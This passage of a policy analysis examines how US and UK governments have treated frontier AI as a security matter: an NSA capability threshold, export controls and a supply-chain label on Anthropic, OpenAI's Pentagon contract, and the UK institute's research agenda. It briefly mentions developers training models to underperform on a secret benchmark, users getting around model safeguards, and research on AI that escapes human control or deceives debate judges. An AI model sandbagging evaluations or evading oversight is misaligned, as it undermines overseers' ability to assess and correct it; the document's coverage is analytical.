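The meaning of "such a determination" is unclear. The clause has referred only to determining the threshold, so on a literal reading the NSA director sets the threshold, but no one is specified to decide whether a given model meets it. Most readers think the director does both. The Federation of American Scientists bases its main objection on this reading, and a letter from Senator Budd's office goes further, interpreting the order as also letting the director decide when to share assessments with developers. In practice, the director probably does both, because an official who sets a secret threshold is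 well placed to say which models meet it. But a company that disputed its label might find the literal reading useful.

Clause 3(b) creates the voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help select "trusted partners". These organisations get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. An electricity company, for example, could use a powerful model to find and fix security flaws in its network before hackers had the same model.

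The government's 30 days come before a model's release to these trusted partners, so the model could go first to the government, then to the partners, and only then to the public. The public could wait much longer than 30 days, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before everyone else.

Clause 3(c) says that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The words "in this section" mean that the clause does not restrict powers agencies have under other laws. Section 5 says that the order does not affect those powers, and that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company that objected to its label would have to sue under some other law.

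### The order and the six steps

The table compares the order with the six steps by which routine work could turn AI into a security issue.

| Part of the order | What it requires | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) and 2(b) | Defence bodies prioritise protecting their own systems | None |
| 2(c) | CISA issues directives to civilian agencies and helps hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate | Tools and templates spread |
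| 2(d) | The Treasury forms a clearinghouse with industry for finding and fixing software flaws, consulting the NSA and CISA | Tools and templates spread |
| 2(e) | The budget office looks for grant money for AI that detects flaws | Tools and templates spread |
| 2(f) | The personnel office expands hiring of cybersecurity specialists | People with security careers arrive |
| 3(a), the decision | The NSA director makes the determination | A mandate moves |
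| 3(a), the benchmark | Agencies measure models by their hacking ability | Staff re-sort risks into threat categories |
| 3(a), the secrecy | Agencies classify the process and share results "as appropriate" | Access rules change |
| 3(b) | Developers give the government early access under nondisclosure terms and help choose trusted partners | Access rules change |
| 3(c) | No mandatory licence | None; it limits the new mandate |
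| 4 | Prosecutors prioritise crimes that involve AI | None |

Clause 3(a) covers three of the steps in two sentences, more than any other clause. The match with hiring is weak because the new specialists are for government cybersecurity in general, and the order doesn't assign them to review models.

None of the clauses covers the last step, in which the arrangement comes to seem normal. The word "maintain" suggests that Trump expected the benchmarking to last, but a later president could quickly revoke the order.

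Section 3 meets both parts of the test for turning AI into a security issue. It treats a model's hacking ability as a matter of national security, and it gives an intelligence agency a decision that companies and the public cannot check.

### The restriction on Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreigners use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed the requirement on 12 June as an export control, a tool used mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology out of foreign hands. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known case in which the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model.

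The restriction applied to people inside the United States because export law includes "deemed exports". If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, the law can treat this as an export to France. The restriction therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It was also hard to apply only to foreign users, since many people use a model through another company's software, which may not record their nationality. This is probably why Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

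The Commerce Department did not legally contradict the executive order, because clause 3(c) covers only Section 3 and the department was using a separate power. This distinction may not reassure a company whose newest product has just gone offline.

The NSA may have had a part in this. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the government's concerns came from Amazon executives and NSA reviewers, who worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. This is a minor outlet, so the claim needs better support. If the claim is right, the NSA was already influencing which models could stay on the market seven weeks before its threshold was due.

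Anthropic objected that the one technique officials had described to it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company argued that nobody could release a new model if narrow weaknesses like this justified a recall. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress had set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

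The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. These were a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The executive order had used the term "trusted partners" for a voluntary arrangement, and within a month it appeared in a letter about a compulsory one.

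Four days later the department withdrew the controls. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments. Anthropic had thus promised to cooperate on models it had not yet released, under threat of a legal penalty, while the voluntary framework was still a draft.

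On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved, apparently after only a request. The company said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

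Three leading companies had therefore taken part in some form of government review before the framework for it was finished. Forlini suggests that the framework talks were probably meant to formalise what was already happening. The Paris School would expect this order, with the practice first and the official description afterwards. But the practice began with a sudden and forceful government decision, which is less like routine.

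### What companies learned in August

On 3 August the White House said officials had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings.

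According to several of these people, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework does not clearly define either term. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log everyone who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

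This definition does not quite match the order. Clause 3(a) is about what a model can do, while "closed-source" is about how a company distributes it. An open-weight model that could hack as well as a covered one would be at least as dangerous, since its maker could not withdraw it after people had downloaded it. Officials apparently saw the problem, because they told companies they were considering whether to include open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

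Under the framework, officials from various parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, would carry out the review. The NSA director can therefore help decide that a model needs review without controlling the review itself.

Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said he wanted access to "all the models", to use them as well as test them. DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean a security test, a copy running on government computers or an ordinary account with the company. Kosiba named no companies, and his comments did not show that the review programme was fully running.

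On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". He also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and NIST's testing centre about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, and it is unclear whether they all did.

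VandeHei does not name the models, identify his sources or say whether the rejections happened under the executive order. "Rejected" could mean that officials stopped a release, asked for stronger safeguards or decided not to use a model themselves. His report is still the best available evidence of how the NSA uses its position. If it is broadly right, the NSA has more influence over releases than the order formally gives it.

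### How voluntary is it?

Lawyers who advise AI companies agree that the order does not require developers to accept a review. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that the government gets no veto and that developers control when they release a model. The firm also warns that the order's provisions could end up in government contracts and industry guidance. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) nevertheless suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules.

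Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quotes: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." A company can refuse to hand over a model, but the NSA can still decide that the model is covered, using tests the company cannot see. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but a bank or a foreign government might hesitate to buy a product after learning that American intelligence considered it unusually good at hacking.

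Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, also expects companies that stay out to come under pressure as their competitors join. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the arrangement a "soft compliance system" in 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. She thinks a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

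Ji is probably right about the largest American companies, because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. A company that declined a review would break no law, but the Commerce Department could restrict its model the same evening. The company's lawyers may consider that risk even if officials neither threaten nor intend it. The scheme may be more voluntary for smaller companies, if only because some of them did not know what was in the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that they might stay out as a result.

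### Should the NSA be the judge?

Supporters of the order have a good practical case. The House Republican Policy Committee describes the review as an "early look" that makes the government more aware of security risks. VandeHei overgeneralises in writing that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack-test the best models, since NIST's centre found real weaknesses in an OpenAI product and nuclear scientists at the Energy Department have run their own tests. The claim is more convincing for hacking. Knowing which flaws spies have already found helps in judging whether a model has found something new and dangerous, and the NSA knows more about those flaws than a civilian office could.

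There is also a reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark secret, as with the nuclear tests. If the tasks were public, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the label. This justifies hiding the tasks, but not obviously every rule about who decides, who can appeal and what the label means.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it. This objection needs some refinement, because regulators often do both. A food safety agency may set the limit for a contaminant and then test the food, but it usually takes comments on the limit before publishing it and has to defend its decisions if a company appeals. Ropes & Gray note that the NSA's criteria will not go through public comment and that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them. Outsiders would have trouble noticing if the director set the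 threshold so low that it delayed harmless models or so high that dangerous ones escaped review.

The NSA also has an interest in the models it judges, because a new model that is very good at hacking is both a danger to assess and a tool the agency might want. According to a New York Times report that DiMolfetta cites, the NSA has been experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos, both to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If NSA staff used a model during its 30 days of review to find a flaw in a common operating system, they could tell the manufacturer, which would protect everyone who uses the system, or keep quiet and use the flaw for spying. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models, but the terms are not public. None of the reports accuses the NSA of misusing its access.

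Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to put a civilian-led body in charge, argues that this work belongs "where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A civilian agency would still need the NSA's help with the hardest tests, but it could make the decision itself, as a court does after hearing an expert witness.

The choice of trusted partners can also give some companies a commercial advantage. A bank that gets a covered model early can repair its systems before its competitors can, and a security firm can use the model to build products. Ropes & Gray warns of a tiered system in which some companies regularly get the most capable models first. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners, and by August it was still unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

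The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A rule might admit companies that run power grids and can protect a model from theft. Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot without revealing anything about the threshold. They would also give NIST a decision to make, whereas the order only requires other agencies to consult it.

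## How do defense contracts change AI companies and their rules?

The Defense Department buys AI from the same companies whose models the NSA reviews. A review can affect when a company releases a model. Selling to the military can affect whom the company hires, which version of a model it builds and how it lets customers use the model.

### The military bans loosen

In January 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its usage policy's list of forbidden uses for its models, but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. Meta's licence for Llama, its family of open-weight models, also forbade military use until November, when Meta made an exception for American defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors. The same month, Anthropic joined Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a data analysis company with large defence contracts, to bring Claude into secure government systems,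 according to R&D World. In December, OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones.

All of this happened before President Trump returned to office. In April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we have to and are proud to and really want to" work on national security, as Newsio (2025) reports. He was on stage with Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member and the former NSA director who had announced the agency's AI Security Center.

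### An agreement outside the usual rules

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. In July it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to the same amount. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) noted that managing a major contract would help the office survive at a time when it had important posts empty and faced rumours of closure. Bigo found European security agencies looking for new missions for much the same reason.

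OpenAI's deal was an "other transaction agreement", which Congress lets the department use instead of an ordinary procurement contract, mainly for research and prototypes. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for ordinary purchases, mostly does not apply to these agreements, so the two sides can negotiate terms the regulation would otherwise set. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a database record of the deal, lists it as exempt from federal cost accounting standards. OpenAI also did not need a plan for using subcontractors.

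Congress wanted to attract companies that found defence paperwork too much trouble. A prototype project can therefore qualify by giving a significant role to a "nontraditional" contractor, roughly one that has not recently worked under the full cost accounting rules. The definition has no size limit, so it could cover OpenAI, which claimed revenue of $10 billion a year.

A prototype can also lead to a much larger sale. If officials held a competition for the prototype and the company completes it successfully, they can give that company the production work without holding another competition. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), which announced the OpenAI agreement, also lists a contract worth up to $96 million that Booz Allen Hamilton received under this rule, with no competing bids, for civilian mariners' wireless networks. The rule saves the department months of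 choosing a supplier when it has already tested one, but it also means that a company that wins a small early contract may never have to compete for the large one. OpenAI won its agreement in a competition, so it could benefit from the same rule.

### Two million dollars or two hundred million?

The department's notice listed the OpenAI agreement at $200,000,000, which is the ceiling, or the most the department may pay. The department had legally committed only $1,999,998, just under 1 per cent of the ceiling.

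Breaking Defense contrasted the deal with Pentagon technology contracts that have huge headline figures but guarantee only a small part of the money. The deal now looks more like those contracts. By 31 March 2026, according to HigherGov, officials had extended it by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar. They had still obligated about $2 million.

The ceiling shows how much officials were prepared to consider spending, not what the department has spent or will spend, though it may impress investors and competitors. The obligation is better evidence of a commitment, but it is a poor measure of how much the military uses OpenAI's models, because other parts of the military can buy them separately. US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's operations in computer networks, agreed to pay OpenAI $3.5 million for "AI platform training" in October 2025, according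 to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*. The journalist Jack Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, notes that this is about 75 per cent more than the obligation under the better-known "$200 million" deal. He says the contract received little attention partly because USAspending.gov, the main public website for federal spending, leaves out other transaction agreements. Sales through contractors are even harder to count, because when the military buys Palantir software that includes Claude, the department's contract is with Palantir.

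Even the full $200 million would have been only 2 per cent of OpenAI's claimed annual revenue, so money already received cannot explain much of what the companies changed. The prospect of later contracts might explain more.

### Becoming a supplier

Anthropic had to pass several government reviews before it could sell widely to the military. Defence officials vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Claude also needed approvals for cloud systems that hold sensitive government data. A small start-up might run out of money while waiting for these reviews to finish.

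Anthropic built separate models for national security customers, called Claude Gov, which the Defense Department has used since March 2025. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when a user asks for something harmful. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic sees neither the scores nor the prompts. The military's usage policy was also looser, allowing the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

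There was a practical reason for a separate version. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. An agency that studies dangerous diseases needs answers that a company might not give the general public. But the arrangement also means Anthropic, which publishes research on the effects of its models, cannot observe how one of its most powerful customers uses them.

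Companies also need different staff. OpenAI promised to provide the department with engineers who have security clearances, and Poulson reports that Anthropic hired a former Palantir employee to sell to intelligence agencies. Nakasone had led Cyber Command, the agency that later gave OpenAI the $3.5 million agreement. No public evidence shows that he had any part in it, and OpenAI did not answer Poulson's question about conflicts of interest. The Paris School would focus more on habit than on a possible favour. People who have spent their careers in defence are likely to find military work normal and to know whom to call about it.

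### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

Even the military's version of Anthropic's policy forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The department's own security officials had cleared the company while these limits were in force.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted Claude for GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law does not address some of what AI makes possible, so a use could be legal and still dangerous.

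On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the language. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without Anthropic's limits on its use by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence. He was thus threatening either to label the company a security risk or to treat its model as essential to national defence.

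Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that Anthropic was putting "AMERICAN LIVES at risk" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Agencies complied within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had spent a year testing Claude for nuclear dangers, sent Anthropic stop-work orders, though it is unclear which projects they covered.

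The justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael wrote that the risk had grown from "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation to an unacceptable national security threat". Officials rarely describe securitization this directly. Two days after the memo, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract: "I think we are very close here."

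The episode fits the Copenhagen account better than most of the events so far, because two leaders publicly named a threat and announced drastic measures before officials had done the paperwork. But the leaders also needed a legal tool, and Balzacq's idea of a tool that embodies a threat image applies well to the one they chose, which was designed for an older threat. Congress passed the first of the supply-chain laws in 2010 because it was worried about attacks on military networks through a globalised technology industry. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". To use the law against Anthropic, an American company that disagreed with them about a contract, officials had to describe it as a possible saboteur.

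### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth labelled Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to the label go to a different court under each, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. The two courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
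| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Label set aside | Label in force; Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. According to the evidence, Anthropic cannot alter a model once the military has installed it, and the government later narrowed its claim to the risk that a *new* version might be sabotaged. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic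 on Mythos, which would be odd if officials feared sabotage.

The majority in Washington was more sympathetic to the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some national security tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic's motive did not matter, because the broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic had no hidden switch, but the company trains each new version, and the department could not keep using old models "trapped in amber".

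This worry is reasonable for AI in general, because a customer can test a new model and still miss a tendency that the developer put there. It is a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, since every AI company trains its new versions. Anthropic differed because it refused to sign. In rejecting the free speech claim, the majority held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a term, rather than for its views on regulation.

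The judges in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. The rulings still differ on why officials acted. Lin's account better explains the contractor ban and the angry posts, since a department that only wanted a more compliant supplier had no need for either. The majority's account explains why the label came so close to the contract deadline. Officials could have had both motives.

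On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the California case, the government had already appealed in April against an earlier injunction, according to an Anthropic brief (2026).

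Some security professionals sided with Anthropic against the department. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, also supported it.

### What OpenAI signed

A few hours after Trump and Hegseth cut off Anthropic, Altman announced an agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon (Fortune (2026)). It covers classified systems and lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the kind of phrase Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

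The published clauses forbid less than the red lines do. Under the weapons clause, the models will not independently direct weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not forbid the models from directing it independently. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at the time of the agreement, so the department cannot loosen the limits by rewriting its rules. The contract supports this for the main directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date, but the phrase about human control has no date.

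On 2 March, after further talks, OpenAI added a clause barring the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The clause covers personal data bought from commercial brokers, which was a real improvement. OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services; Cyber Command already had one.

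OpenAI relies more on technology to enforce its limits than Anthropic did. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices. The company also operates and updates its own filters, and staff with security clearances monitor the work. These measures may well protect the limits better than a promise in a usage policy, but they also give OpenAI more practical power to interrupt military work than Anthropic had. By the majority's reasoning in Washington, this should make OpenAI the larger supply-chain risk. The department accepted OpenAI anyway, which suggests that officials cared more about agreement to "all lawful purposes" than about who controlled the software.

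OpenAI's rules changed a great deal in about two years. In June 2025, a company official told Breaking Defense that its policies still forbade using its models to develop or use weapons. The clauses OpenAI published in 2026 contain no such general ban.

*Seeing like Big Tech* (Tréguer, 2019) helps explain in part why one company refused and the other signed. It examines how technology companies dealt with governments after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of NSA surveillance in 2013. Companies were more likely to resist when they depended on users' trust, feared competitors or had a strong internal culture. They were more likely to cooperate when they depended on government contracts or feared regulation and criminal penalties. Anthropic's refusal fits this pattern, because it earned most of its money outside government contracts and said that dropping the limits would defeat the purpose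 of the company. In this case, though, competition made it harder to resist. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

Tréguer also warns about "double dealings", in which leaders appear to act on principle while serving their own interests. After Snowden, companies that added encryption won back customers but kept collecting much of the data they needed for advertising. Anthropic's refusal may have helped its reputation, and OpenAI got a contract while promising to calm the dispute. These benefits don't prove that the companies' stated reasons were false. Anthropic at least took a serious risk, since it told the court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

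### The June memorandum

On 6 June 2026 Trump signed the memorandum that directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to deepen partnerships with AI companies, according to DiMolfetta. It also applied the government's position in the Anthropic dispute more broadly. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials can end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct that is inconsistent with" administration policy. Klare expects officials to use this power against companies that add their own limits.

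The memorandum bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance of American citizens. Klare counts this ban among the memorandum's restraints, but it adds little if agencies already had to obey the law. It also doesn't address Anthropic's objection, which was to surveillance that the law allows. The ban could still be useful if it leads to training, audits or punishments that the law alone does not provide.

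The power to end contracts is milder than the supply-chain label, because a company that loses a contract can still sell to everyone else. If Hegseth had used a power like this in February, Anthropic would have lost some business and probably would have had little reason to sue.

### Is this just buying software?

Most government software purchases have nothing to do with securitization. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT for a dollar each (GSA (2025)). The deal did not require anyone to call AI a threat or change who may make decisions about AI. The same was mostly true of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements.

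There is also a good argument that a supplier should not decide how a democracy fights, because elected leaders answer to voters for military decisions and Amodei does not. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Soldiers may be right not to rely on software if they have to wonder whether it will work.

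Both points justify choosing another supplier. Lin agreed that the department was free to do this, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude. The Yale legal blog Notice & Comment observed that the department used a rarely invoked security law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. That step meets both parts of the rule for turning AI into a security issue, because officials treated the company's terms as a threat to the state and used the label to settle who decides what a model is for.

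Defenders of the contracts point out that the companies kept some limits. Anthropic kept both of its own and lost its Pentagon business as a result, while OpenAI has cloud-only access, its filters and its contract clauses. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. But Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the majority had left any replacement for Anthropic with a poor choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". OpenAI would have to weigh that risk before enforcing a limit the department disliked.

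## Which AI risks gain attention and which lose it?

Defence contracts led AI companies to change which uses of their models they forbid. The move towards security could also change which dangers governments study. According to the Paris School, security offices sort risks by adversary, so they tend to overlook harms that don't involve one. Researchers can test this by comparing the plans and results that the British and American AI institutes published before and after "safety" was removed from their names.

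### What Britain's institute planned to study

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and promised that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). The science ministry (DSIT) set out four priorities for testing in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023): abilities that could help attackers, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms and manipulation.

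The institute did test for bias. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes an experiment in which staff invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend a career for each one. They varied the teenagers' sex and their parents' jobs. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it did so 13 per cent of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian instead. A real teenager who took this advice might earn less for life, even though no attacker was involved.

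Even then, staff planned to concentrate next on how AI affects people's psychology and beliefs. That may have had more to do with who worked there than with security. The *third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) announced that the institute had just hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, to lead its work on societal impacts. The tests the institute reported in May 2024 covered hacking, chemistry, biology, AI agents and safeguards. By October, it gave the manipulation of people's beliefs as an example of a societal impact.

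Peter Kyle told Parliament in February 2025 that the institute's work did not centre on bias. That was true of the previous year, but he wrongly suggested that it had always been so. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published that May, has six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (mainly chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. None is about bias or privacy.

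Bias is therefore the clearest case of a topic that the institute actually dropped, although it had mostly done so before it changed its name. In his statement, Kyle left bias to other parts of his department, but he did not say that anyone there would test unreleased models for it, which the institute was unusually well placed to do.

Other work on society grew, which suggests that the institute was concerned with more than enemies. Its work on societal resilience, new in 2025, covers overreliance on AI, unreliable answers that damage health, and economic disruption from labour-market changes. In February 2026 the institute published a pilot study, run alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity in common office tasks. It also studied whether chatbots misinform voters.

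| Topic | Britain's institute | The American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A priority throughout; many publications in 2026 | A named risk since June 2025 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | A priority throughout; few published details | A named risk since June 2025; a public chemistry test in 2026 |
| Criminal misuse | Part of its misuse work in 2023; its own team from 2025 | Not among the duties announced in 2025 |
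| Foreign models | Tests of Chinese models in 2026 | A stated duty since June 2025; several tests of Chinese models |
| Loss of human control | A priority from 2023; much more work after 2025 | Not among the 2025 duties; joint guidance in October 2026 |
| Bias | Tested in 2023; no research area of its own by May 2025 | Not among the 2025 duties |
| Work and society | Wider from 2025 | Not among the 2025 duties |

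### What it published

The institute's blog lists 25 posts from before the renaming and 72 from then until 26 October 2026. Going by titles and summaries, about 17 of the later posts are mainly about models that misbehave or escape human control, or about ways to catch them. About nine are about hacking and six about safeguards against misuse. Four are about AI's influence on people, four about its effects on work and society, three about crime, and two about chemistry and biology. The rest cover testing methods, software and partnerships. Of the 25 earlier posts, only one was clearly about loss of control and one about hacking.

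This measure is rough because another reader would sort some posts differently, and because a conference notice counts as much as a year's research. The institute was also growing, so it published more about most things.

The count is least useful for chemistry and biology, because the institute left the details of that work out of its agenda. The science secretary wrote in a letter about the institute that its staff work closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess what models can do in this area, so the count of two posts is a very poor measure of how much work goes on.

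All nine hacking posts appeared in 2026, more than a year after the institute was renamed. Research takes time to plan, so an early decision to favour cyber work could explain some of the delay. But the models had also become better at hacking. In May 2026 the institute reported that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster. Its staff would have had good reason to write about this even if the institute had kept its old name.

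### Alignment research at a security institute

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and AI control research tries to stop a system from doing serious harm even if its goals are wrong. Both have long been central to AI safety, so critics of the new name might have expected them to be dropped first.

Within a month of its renaming, AISI had started calling loss of control over AI a security risk. *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* described developers losing control of highly intelligent systems as one of the "security risks" the institute was working on. The alignment team's agenda that May was about dangerous systems "which are not under human control", and the team wrote that no known technical remedy was reliable for AI beyond human level.

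Some of this research is far from what intelligence agencies normally do. The alignment team wants mathematical proofs that if a training process runs until it settles, the resulting system will be honest. It also needs separate evidence that real training does settle. One proposed method has AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. A dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest one would need an impossibly long time to refute it, a known problem that the team hoped to get around.

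The team that studies autonomous systems also borrows techniques from nuclear power and aviation. One of them, fault tree analysis, starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could have caused it. The team did this traditional safety engineering in an office with "security" in its name.

Grants followed the same pattern. Before the renaming, the institute invited researchers to apply for grants of up to £200,000 each to study AI's risks to society, and it named 20 winners in April 2025. Its later call for alignment research offered between £50,000 and £1 million per project, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. By February 2026 the alignment programme had 60 projects and £27 million in total, some of it from other funders.

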